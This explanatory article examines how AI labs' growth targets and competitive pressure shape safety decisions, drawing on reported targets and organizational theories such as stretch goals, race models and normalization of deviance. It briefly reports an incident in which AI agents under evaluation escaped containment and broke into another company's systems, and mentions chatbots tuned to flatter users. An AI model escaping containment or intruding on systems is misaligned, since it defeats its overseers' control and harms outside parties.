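# Extreme growth targets at AI labs and their effect on safety decisions

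## Growth targets and safety decisions at AI labs

AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok). Each has set itself large growth targets, such as reaching a billion users by the end of a given year. They also decide how long to test a new model for dangerous abilities, what protections to build around it, and whether to release it. Critics, including some former employees, argue that the pursuit of growth weakens these precautions. The labs' leaders generally reply that growth pays for the precautions, and that a careful company with few users and little money would have no influence on how AI develops.

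### The basic terms

A growth target is a stated figure or date for users, revenue, computing power or releases that a company tries to reach. A forecast is weaker because it only records what managers expect, but in practice the two can be hard to distinguish, since a company that gives investors a forecast while raising money will face consequences for missing it. A commitment, such as a contract for data centers, is more binding than either because the company must pay whether or not the customers arrive.

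Some targets are stretch goals, meaning they look impossible with a company's current abilities and methods. To reach one, the company has to find a new way of working or give something up.

Production pressure is pressure to deliver more or sooner, and it competes with precautions. Its sources include growth targets, rivals' launches, and large bills to pay.

A safety decision is a choice about testing, safeguards, safety staff and computing power, or about whether and when to train or release a model. Most safety decisions are small compared with stopping a launch. Examples include running a test for three days instead of ten and leaving a post on a safety team empty for half a year.

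### From training to release

A new model goes through roughly the following stages, though labs overlap them and use different names. Safety decisions fall at every one.

1. Planning. Managers choose the size of the model and the computing power for it. They also settle how much computing power goes to safety research instead, and whether to train the model at all.
2. Pretraining. The model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, over weeks or months. Engineers decide which dangerous material to filter out, whether to test the model partway, and how to guard it against theft.
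3. Post-training. Engineers train the model further, on examples and by rewarding good answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Their choice of what to reward affects whether it refuses dangerous requests and how far it flatters the user.
4. Internal use. Staff often start working with the model before the public can. Someone has to decide what the model may do inside the company, and who watches it.
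5. Testing. Staff and sometimes outsiders measure dangerous capabilities, for instance in biology or hacking, and try to make the model misbehave. The decisions concern which tests to run, for how long, and on which version.
6. Safeguards. Engineers add filters, account checks and monitoring, and test whether these hold.
7. Release review. This is the internal step at which a lab decides whether it may launch the model.
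8. Rollout. The lab opens access, often in steps, watches for trouble, and decides whether to restrict or withdraw the model.

The final version of a model exists only near the end of development. If training runs late and the launch date does not move, less time is left for testing and safeguards.

At the release review, the lab applies its safety framework, a set of published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" in any of these areas, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under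 the oversight of a board committee. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, also ties stronger safeguards to stronger capabilities.

The companies write these rules and can amend them. The executives who make the final decision on a launch also answer to investors for growth.

### The targets and what became of them

OpenAI's best-documented target is one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. GZERO Media's *Can OpenAI reach 1 billion users* described this goal when ChatGPT had 250 million, so the company meant to quadruple its audience in about a year. In April 2026 Berber Jin reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had missed the target. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users* mentions that the board had also questioned the spending on data centers. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI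 missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the Journal story, OpenAI had also missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told other leaders that the company might be unable to pay for future computing power if sales did not grow fast enough.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI dismissed the story as "prime clickbait" and said it was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Later public figures nevertheless support the report that OpenAI missed its user target. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives a figure of 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, two months after the deadline. OpenAI announced its first billion users on July 31, counting all its products.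 A day earlier, Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) had reported from internal data that ChatGPT alone was close to a billion. By November 2, according to Sacra, an investor-research site, OpenAI's Adam Fry was saying that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from one billion two months before. The company therefore reached its target seven or eight months late and then kept growing.

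Its revenue has been less steady. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of at least $70 billion by the end of December, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. The figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September. It was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the internal outlook for the quarter, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026), which relayed another Wall Street Journal report. That implies an internal outlook of a little over $60 billion, below what OpenAI told investors, although the two numbers may refer to different dates. The Journal's sources blamed much of the stall on a weak reception for the model GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that it was at an early stage of realizing the technology's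 economic potential and that its advertising business was growing fast, according to 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, published by the Korean outlet iNews24. The company also pointed to its more than $130 billion in cash.

The computing-power goals are the largest. In his September 2025 essay *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman described a factory that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. OpenAI's total computing capacity in 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), so the factory would match it about every two weeks. Altman wrote that this would take years and need innovation "at every level of the stack", which closely fits the definition of a stretch goal. The user target fits less well, because OpenAI came close to meeting it by the deadline with its existing product.

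OpenAI first spoke of spending commitments above $1.4 trillion. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* that by February 2026 the company was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion by 2030 and forecasting more than $280 billion in revenue for that year. The first figure had no clear end date, so the difference may not be a simple cut. 박 puts computing commitments at about $750 billion up to the end of the decade.

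Other labs have comparable goals. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic aimed for $9 billion in annualized revenue by the end of that year and $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2025 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted 500 million Gemini users by the end of the year. Mark Zuckerberg also wrote in January that he expected Meta's assistant to serve more than a billion people in 2025. In July 2025 Musk set xAI a goal of operating the equivalent of 50 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, within five years.

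| Lab | Target or forecast | Date stated or reported | Source | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by end of 2025 | Reported April 2026 | Business Standard | Missed; reached in the summer of 2026 |
| OpenAI | $70 billion annualized revenue by end of 2026 | October 2026 | Dina | $50 billion at end of November |
| OpenAI | Over $280 billion revenue in 2030 | February 2026 | Ghaffary | Not yet due |
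| OpenAI | One gigawatt of new infrastructure a week | September 2025 | Altman | No fixed date |
| Anthropic | $9 billion annualized revenue by end of 2025; $20–26 billion in 2026 | October 2025 | Reuters | Met; over $30 billion by April 2026 |
| Google | 500 million Gemini users by end of 2025 | January 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Met; 650 million monthly users by October 2025 |
| Meta | Over 1 billion people using Meta AI in 2025 | January 2025 | Zuckerberg | Met in May 2025, counting monthly users |
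| xAI | Computing power equal to 50 million H100s within five years | July 2025 | Musk | Not yet due |

The user figures are not directly comparable. Google and Meta counted monthly users, a looser measure than OpenAI's count of weekly users. Meta could also offer its assistant to people already using WhatsApp and Instagram.

### Where the ambition comes from

Much of the thinking behind such numbers comes from Silicon Valley's startup culture. In "Startup = Growth" (2012), Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, defined a startup as a company designed to grow fast. He wrote that 5% to 7% a week was a good rate for the young companies in his program and that 10% was exceptional. Compounded over a year, growth of 5% a week multiplies a company's size by nearly 13, 7% by about 34, and 10% by 142. Graham advised founders to choose a weekly rate and then judge every activity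 by whether it helped them reach it. He meant this to keep companies of a few people focused, and companies that small can usually do little harm to outsiders.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. His January 2019 essay "How To Be Successful" recommends "adding another zero" to one's measure of success, whether that is money, status or impact on the world. He also wrote that he wanted each new project, if it succeeded, to make the rest of his career look like a footnote. OpenAI's target of quadrupling its users in a year requires growth of about 2.7% a week, which is modest by Graham's measure, but OpenAI was starting from 250 million users, while Graham had in mind companies with a few hundred customers.

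The other leaders give somewhat different reasons. Musk said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI, then concluded that it was coming regardless and that he would rather take part than watch. Zuckerberg said on a podcast that September that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more openly torn. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year put Anthropic under intense commercial pressure, and that its safety work made this harder. He also said that Anthropic does not buy all the computing power his own expectations might justify because it could go bankrupt if the revenue came a year late.

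### The founders' case for growth

The simplest defense of extreme growth targets is that growth is the mission. OpenAI says it exists to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and people who can't get access don't benefit. Altman argued for building enough computing power that nobody has to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student on earth. Advertising helps keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Wide use may also help safety directly. OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting the problems that turn up in use. It says laboratory tests miss much of what millions of users will find.

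Another argument for growth is that safety-focused labs need to be at the frontier. OpenAI's 2018 charter stated that the organization had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Staying there costs billions of dollars, which must come from customers or from investors who expect customers. The argument assumes that a careful developer will stay careful while it competes and that its presence will not speed everyone up, but growth itself might undermine both assumptions.

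Another defense of growth is that it funds safety research. The strongest models are expensive to run and study, and a lab without revenue cannot study them for long. Friar describes a flywheel in which computing power leads to better research, research to better products, products to revenue, and revenue to "the next wave of compute and innovation". Her essay is about the business, so it would be unfair to expect a safety budget in it. But nothing in the flywheel automatically directs money to safety, so the defense holds only to the extent that someone decides to spend revenue on it.

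### Four routes from a target to a safety decision

A growth target can affect a safety decision even if no one wants a less safe product, most obviously by reducing the time for testing. For example, a company promises a launch by a certain date, training takes longer than planned, and testers get five days instead of the three weeks they expected. They run fewer tests, or test an earlier version of the model. A short test period alone is weak evidence of harm, because automated tests now do in hours what used to take people weeks. It is stronger evidence when the testers asked for more time.

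Growth targets can also draw resources away from safety when no deadline is near. Friar gives OpenAI's computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, with annualized revenue of $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. Revenue was therefore roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years. Friar adds that more computing power would have brought faster growth. An executive who assumed that revenue depends directly on capacity would estimate that reserving 1% of the 2025 capacity for safety research loses about $200 million a year in sales. The relation may be looser than this, since a company also buys more computing power when it gains customers. Growth can also give safety teams more resources. Capacity rose more than ninefold in two years, so a safety team could have received a shrinking share of it and still ended up with far more than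 before.

A growth target can also outweigh other concerns because growth is easier to measure than harm. Labs get exact user counts every day, while harm to users emerges slowly and people dispute its causes. Suppose a product team runs an A/B test, showing two versions of a chatbot to different users, and keeps whichever brings more people back. The count rises whether people return because the answers were useful or because the chatbot flattered them. After enough such tests, the product has changed without anyone deciding to put growth ahead of users' welfare. The risk is greatest when the goal is narrow and the deadline is near, as with OpenAI's reported aim in October 2025 of raising daily users by 5% before the new year. Revenue from businesses may instead encourage caution, since corporate customers tend to leave a supplier whose product embarrasses them.

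Of the ways growth targets can affect safety decisions, discouraged dissent is the hardest to observe. An engineer who raises a problem a week before launch puts colleagues' work at risk, and perhaps the value of their shares and the engineer's own. If earlier warnings changed nothing, or hurt the people who gave them, the next person may keep quiet, and release reviewers then see fewer problems than staff know about. Founders' voting control can make this worse by leaving no one in the company able to overrule them. A lab that hears a warning, weighs it and launches anyway has not silenced anyone and may have judged correctly, and the person who gave the warning is not always well placed to tell.

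These are possible routes, but organization theorists' formal models of them do not all predict more risk. A company comfortably ahead of its target may even become more cautious because it has something to lose.

### A lab's own targets and pressure from rivals

Competition could produce all of these effects without any growth target, but the remedy would be different. A board can loosen its company's target whenever it likes, while addressing a race among several companies calls for an agreement between them or a law.

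In practice, the effects of growth targets and competition are hard to separate. According to People Matters' *ChatGPT growth tops 10% as Sam Altman reassures OpenAI employees*, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo in December 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on key benchmarks. He asked for dramatic improvements to ChatGPT's speed, personalization and reliability, and OpenAI sidelined several other projects, reportedly including advertising experiments and a personal assistant. On its face this was a response to a rival, but December was also the deadline for reaching a billion weekly users, and ChatGPT was short of that target. In February Altman reassured employees that monthly growth was back above 10%, a rate that would triple the user base in a year. Meanwhile, Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, had left after clashing with the leadership over resources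 for longer-term work. His projects concerned continuous learning and reasoning, so the episode is evidence that the push for ChatGPT shifted resources within the company, but not that it took them from safety.

Rivals also affect whether a lab meets its targets, and sometimes what the targets are. The Journal's sources attributed OpenAI's missed sales goals to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. In September 2026, reports put OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion, about $20 billion too high. According to the Financial Times account that Dina cites, the error came from investors trying to compare the company directly with Anthropic. Competition is also more dangerous for a lab that has already committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, because it can less afford to lose customers.

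Timing can help somewhat in distinguishing the effect of growth targets from that of competition. Targets fall due on dates set long in advance, such as the end of a quarter, while most rivals' launches do not. If a lab shortened its tests at the end of a quarter when no competitor was about to release anything, its own target would be the more likely cause. Competition would be more likely if the lab kept to its schedule until a rival announced a launch and then hurried. Checking this would require records of test periods and internal targets over several years, which no lab publishes. The available evidence comes from leaks, court documents and accounts by people who worked at the labs, and much of it concerns OpenAI.

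## Theories of how a hard target changes risk taking

Older work on organizations gives some idea of what to look for in the evidence from the labs. Researchers disagree about whether a company that falls behind its target will gamble or become more cautious. Some explain how precautions can weaken even when the company does not gamble.

### When a near miss counts as failure

Richard Cyert and James March set out the basic idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). A manager picks an aspiration level, the result she treats as the line between success and failure. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) explains that managers accept more risk below that line than above it because the wish to escape a failure is stronger than the wish to extend a success. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), March and Zur Shapira compared this theory with executives' own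 views of risk. They concluded that managers pay little attention to probability estimates and a great deal to critical performance targets.

Suppose a manager can choose between two plans. The safe plan yields 90 for certain. The risky plan yields 110 with probability 0.4 and 40 otherwise, for an average of 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 40 = 68. An owner who cares about the average prefers the safe plan, which yields 22 more. But if the owner judges the manager only on reaching 100, the manager chooses the risky plan, because it has a 40% chance of reaching the target and the safe plan has none. If the target is 85, she chooses the safe plan, which always succeeds. She chooses the risky plan for any target above 90 and up to 110. Above 110, neither plan can succeed, and she has to find another or give up.

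Few companies judge a manager on the target alone. If this manager also cares about the result itself, and reaching 100 brings her a bonus worth B on the same scale, the risky plan is worth 68 + 0.4B to her and the safe plan 90. She gambles only if B is more than 55. The target has to matter a lot to her before it outweighs the average loss of 22 from choosing the risky plan.

For a lab, the safe plan might be to test a model for another month, which produces a good product but misses the launch date. The risky plan is to launch on time and hope that no serious flaw turns up. Moving the date back a month has the same effect as lowering the target from 100 to 85, because the safe plan then counts as a success.

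Real launches rarely go wrong as often as six times in ten, but the argument still holds when failures are less frequent if they are bad enough. Suppose launching on time yields 110 with 95% probability and a loss of L otherwise. The average is 104.5 − 0.05L, which is below 90 if L exceeds 290. A manager who always launched on time would then meet her target 95% of the time and could look successful for years, despite making the worse choice at every launch.

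The company may not bear the whole loss either. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that a firm without enough assets to cover the harm it causes has too little reason to take care. If L is 400 but the company can lose at most 100, launching on time is worth 99.5 to the company and only 84.5 once everyone else's losses are counted, so the company would hurry even without a target.

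Aspiration levels, the standards by which companies judge their own results, also change. Audia and Greve studied Japanese shipbuilders and estimated how quickly each company's past results changed its aspiration level. For return on equity, the best fit gave a weight of one-tenth to the previous aspiration level and nine-tenths to the latest performance, so a good year became the new standard almost at once. Something similar may happen at a lab that judges itself by growth. After two years of roughly tripling, OpenAI's annualized revenue multiplied by about two and a half by the end of November 2026 but still fell short of the company's internal outlook.

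The prediction that managers take more risk below a target reverses when a company comes close to collapse. March and Shapira argued that managers' attention can shift from the aspiration level to the survival point, the performance at which the organization fails. They then see further losses as a danger and avoid risk. Audia and Greve tested this on 11 listed shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, using factory expansion as the risky decision. As return on equity fell further below a company's historical standard, the smallest firms invested less in machinery and the largest invested more. On some other measures, the large firms hardly reacted. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* similarly found that most managers sought risk below a target, but most of those who faced ruinous losses became cautious.

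Under this theory, Google and Meta, whose older businesses are very profitable, should take more risks when their AI products fall behind. A company that depends on AI for nearly all its income may be closer to its survival point and therefore more cautious. Amodei's reluctance to buy as much computing power as his own forecasts might justify is consistent with this.

However, the risk in these studies is to the company's own money. A shipbuilder that cancels a new factory is being cautious in every sense, but a lab could protect its finances by canceling a data center and cutting its safety staff. Fear of bankruptcy might therefore make a lab less ambitious without making its models any safer.

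### Which companies can afford a stretch goal

A stretch goal is harder than the target of 100 in the example, because no available plan reaches it. Sitkin's *Stretch Goals* defines such a goal by its extreme difficulty and its extreme novelty, meaning that nobody knows a path to it. Whether a stretch goal helps depends on how well the organization has been doing and how much slack it has, meaning spare money, time or staff. The grid below shows how Sitkin expects a stretch goal to affect an organization and how likely he thinks the organization is to set one.

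| | Little slack | Plenty of slack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recent performance | Neutral to harmful; low likelihood | Most helpful; lowest likelihood |
| Weak recent performance | Most harmful; highest likelihood | Neutral to helpful; high likelihood |

Slack lets a company absorb failed experiments, and recent success makes staff more inclined to see a hard goal as an opportunity. Sitkin expects a company without these to become fearful, look for quick fixes, and divert resources in ways that destroy useful routines. At a lab, testing before release is one of the routines at risk. In *The paradox of stretch goals*, Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011) concluded that such goals are "most seductive for organizations that can least afford the risks". Three of them set a stricter condition in *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (See, Miller and Sitkin,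 2023), which holds that stretch goals are valuable only when strong performance and slack are both present.

A fast-growing lab with heavy losses is hard to place in the grid. OpenAI's performance is strong compared with the previous year but weak compared with its own outlook. It has $130 billion in cash and expected to spend $600 billion by 2030. If spread evenly, that spending comes to about $120 billion a year, so the cash alone would cover about thirteen months. A company can also have plenty of cash but lack other kinds of slack, such as idle chips or spare weeks before a launch, which a safety team may need more.

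A lab could therefore be at the top right of the grid just after raising money and move toward the bottom left after a few months of disappointing sales, which would make the same goal more dangerous.

The other half of the paradox, about which organizations set stretch goals, fits the labs less well. Altman published his gigawatt-a-week plan while OpenAI's revenue was tripling, when, on Sitkin's account, the company should have had little interest in such goals. *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance* suggests one reason. Established companies usually base their goals on past results, but young companies have no such routine, and their founders often choose stretch goals instead.

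Investors may also welcome the extra risk. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword*, the management scholar Shayne Gary says aggressive targets make sense for a venture capital firm that needs only one company in ten to pay off, but less sense for a family with most of its wealth in one business. People exposed to a dangerous AI model are more like the family, since another lab's success would not make up for a disaster.

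How much a hard goal leads to useful discoveries depends on the cost of trying things. *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance* contrasts toothpaste, which a company can test cheaply in a small market, with a new airliner, which it must design and build before learning much. An AI lab can also test changes to a chatbot's interface cheaply, but a new frontier model is closer to the airliner, because the lab spends most of the money before it knows what the model can do. A stretch goal may therefore produce many small experiments on the interface but only a few large bets on models.

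### Measured growth and unmeasured safety

Economists have a simpler explanation that doesn't require a threshold or a preference for risk. Paying teachers by test scores may raise scores but reduce students' curiosity, because teachers spend their time on what the tests measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) turned this common complaint into a model of how an employer should pay someone with several tasks.

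In one version, a homeowner hires a contractor who divides his time between careful work, t₁, and finishing on schedule, t₂. The homeowner can measure only the second. The contractor finds both equally taxing, and he is happy to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay. The value of the job is B(t₁, t₂), which is zero if he spends no time on care.

If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on care. He spends all his hours on speed and none on care, and the job is worthless. With a flat wage, he has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if punctuality is easy to measure.

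That result depends on strong assumptions, above all that effort moves freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general condition. When the unmeasured task gets no reward of its own, the employer should reward the measured task only if

B₁ > B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ is the value of a little more measured work and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The ratio is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces, and it comes from the worker's cost of effort. Suppose an extra hour on growth is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of safety work, which is worth 30 an hour. The company gains 10 and loses 15, so it should not reward growth at all.

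The ratio can also be negative, if doing one task makes the other easier. The case for rewarding growth is then stronger than it would be if growth were the only benefit. OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment implies something like this, since engineers who watch how people use a product will also find its flaws. Much of the dispute between the labs and their critics is about whether this ratio is positive or negative, and the answer probably varies by safety task. Running a popular product may make it easier to monitor misuse, but not to spend an extra month testing before launch.

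Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy is to split the jobs. One person does the easily measured work for strong rewards, and another does the hard-to-measure work for a flat wage. A separate safety team follows this principle, though imperfectly if its members own shares that gain value with growth. The executive who approves a launch cannot split the job this way, because the decision involves both growth and safety. An employer can also use rules in place of rewards, such as a minimum testing period that no launch date can shorten. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from a narrow focus on pay toward this wider set of instruments.

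### Drift toward the boundary of safe operation

Precautions can also weaken at a company that pays no bonuses for growth. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, doubted that individual errors explained industrial accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described work as moving within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff save effort to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. People constantly make small changes to how they work, and they tend to keep the changes that save money or effort.

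Backup protections hide the weakening of individual safeguards. If one weakens, the others still hold and nothing visible happens, so each team may rely on precautions that other teams are relaxing too. Suppose a lab has four independent safeguards against some misuse, and each lets through one attempt in ten. One attempt in 10,000 then gets past all four. If every team relaxes its safeguard until it lets through three in ten, each team sees its own failures triple, but the number of attempts that get past all four rises 81-fold, to 81 in 10,000.

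Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could keep work from drifting toward the boundary of safe operation only while they continued, because the pressure for efficiency never stops. He also doubted that a wider safety margin alone would help, since people adapt and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. The capability thresholds in a safety framework partly do this, but a lab knows much less about where a model becomes dangerous than an engineer knows about the limits of a ship.

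*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation checks whether the theory is consistent, but it doesn't show whether a particular company is drifting. The theory applies whether the pressure comes from a growth target or another source, such as a price war.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI, without growth targets. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1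 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The case of two teams that know each other's capabilities is easy to work out. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it would then get. Overtaking does not pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

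The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Both teams would prefer more safety, but the leader would lose the race if it chose a higher level.

Adding teams usually increases the danger because it narrows the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. The danger falls if skill matters more than risk taking, since leads are then wider. According to *Racing to the precipice*, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. The formula suggests this is because a leader that knows its lead is tiny has to cut safety almost to nothing. That is an argument against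 publicizing who is ahead, but not against sharing safety research.

In the model, labs race once for a decisive prize. Real labs release new models every few months, and a lab that loses one round can win the next, so their incentives to cut safety may be weaker than in the model. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that labs are unlikely to end up with very low safety because they have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. These options are better for everyone only if each lab can trust or check the others.

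### Normalization of deviance

In all these models, somebody knows that a precaution has been dropped. But when the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, she found that the people involved were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and investigators used the idea again after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

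Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the same process threatens AI labs. They compare the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identify four mechanisms. Production pressure makes precautions look like obstacles. Past success gives false assurance. Divisions within the organization keep warnings from the people who could act on them. Outside oversight loses its independence.

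The evidence for these mechanisms at AI labs is uneven. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted to those who urge caution, as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite for this predate ChatGPT. One of those three is the race model, which derives what teams would do under certain assumptions and contains no observations of a lab. For false assurance, they cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. The incident is direct evidence of a failed safeguard, but normalization depends on a series of releases in which nothing seems to go wrong. OpenAI also published the report, which staff would not do if they had stopped noticing the problem.

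There is better evidence that warnings fail to influence decisions, because several safety researchers have left labs and said so publicly. However, people who leave in protest are not a random sample of employees. Barkett and colleagues are right that the labs write and enforce most of their own rules. But AI never had strong independent oversight to lose, so the comparison with Boeing and its regulator is loose.

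Apart from the three historical cases, Barkett and colleagues describe conditions that could lead to normalization but offer little evidence that it is happening. They largely accept this, writing that "consistency is not proof". They also chose only organizations that had disasters. A review they cite found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and most organizations in those industries do not have a catastrophe in a given year. The four mechanisms may therefore be common and only occasionally lead to disaster. If so, finding them at a lab would be of little help in judging how much danger it is in.

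The analogy is most useful where a lab has a written rule it could deviate from. Barkett and colleagues propose tracking revisions to safety frameworks over time. Revisions should follow new safety findings if labs are learning, and should loosen the rules after competitive events if labs are normalizing deviance. But rivals launch models so often that almost any revision will follow some launch within weeks, so a researcher would need to show that the match is closer than chance. To learn anything about growth targets, the researcher would also need to add their deadlines to the timeline.

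### What each theory predicts

Several of these processes could operate at the same lab. They differ in when precautions should weaken, and where.

| Theory | What an observer should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level | Test periods shrink when a lab is short of a target and the deadline is close, then recover once it meets the target | Equally short tests when the lab is comfortably ahead |
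| Survival point | A lab near bankruptcy cuts expensive bets, while a rich company that is behind makes more of them | Labs respond to missed targets in the same way whatever their finances |
| Stretch-goal paradox | The same goal disrupts testing more at a lab with little slack and poor recent results | Disruption is unrelated to slack or recent results |
| Multitask model | Safety work shrinks steadily wherever the same staff get rewards for growth, with no rush near deadlines | Stronger growth rewards leave safety work by the same staff unchanged |
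| Drift toward the boundary | Several safeguards weaken a little at a time, each for a sensible local reason | Safeguards stay constant through long periods of cost pressure |
| Race model | Safety falls as rivals catch up and recovers when one lab is far ahead, whatever the labs' own targets | Precautions do not change with the gap between labs |
| Normalization of deviance | Staff come to treat an exception to a safety rule as normal after releases without visible harm | Staff keep treating exceptions as violations, or loosen rules only after new safety evidence |

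## Experiments on stretch goals, risk taking and cheating

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of hard targets by randomly assigning them to some companies and easier targets to others. Shayne Gary told UNSW BusinessThink that few organizations would agree to set different goals for similar business units and stick with them. He added that case studies can't show what would have happened without the goal. Researchers have therefore mostly studied students and managers in simulations and short paid tasks.

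### A simulated airline

Gary, Yang and colleagues had people run a simulated start-up airline in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (2017). Each quarter, they chose aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing and the range of services. An airline that buys planes faster than it trains staff gives worse service, loses customers and may go bankrupt. A round lasted ten simulated years. Everyone was supposed to play three rounds, and the researchers analyzed the third because players knew the game by then.

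In the first study, 134 managers from an executive MBA course played in 50 teams of two or three. The analysis covers 39 teams, because ten ran out of time and one made a data entry error. In the second study, 59 students played alone and could earn up to $65. Moderate and stretch goals were assigned at random. The moderate goal was the median profit in pilot tests, and the stretch goal was the profit that only the top tenth had reached. This stretch goal was mild because some pilot players had already reached it, whereas nobody has yet built a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week.

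| Total profit over ten years | Teams, moderate goal | Teams, stretch goal | Students, moderate goal | Students, stretch goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | $60 million | $315 million | $144 million | $820 million |
| Median result | $120 million | $6 million | $138 million | $185 million |
| Average result | $113 million | $144 million | $149 million | $359 million |
| Standard deviation | $113 million | $219 million | $114 million | $533 million |

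The clearest effect of stretch goals in both studies was a much wider spread of results. Only 19% of the teams and 13% of the students with stretch goals reached them or came close. Among all the students with stretch goals, the top fifth made an average of $953 million and the rest an average of $120 million.

Gary and colleagues concluded that stretch goals raised neither median nor average profit. The conclusion about the average is less secure because they compared averages after taking logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few enormous profits. The students' raw average was about $210 million higher with stretch goals, with a standard error of about $100 million calculated from the published figures, so the stretch goal may well have raised average profit in that study. A higher average matters to a venture capital firm, but a more cautious owner would also look at the spread.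 Average profit divided by its standard deviation was 0.67 for students with stretch goals and 1.31 for those with moderate ones. For teams, the figures were 0.66 and 1.00, a difference that could be due to chance.

The students also answered questions about risk and commitment before each round. By the third round, those with stretch goals rated their willingness to take risks at 6.2 on average, compared with 4.4 for the others. The students with stretch goals also made more drastic changes, such as raising or cutting fares by over 30% in a single quarter. Aspiration-level theory predicts this behavior in people far below a target.

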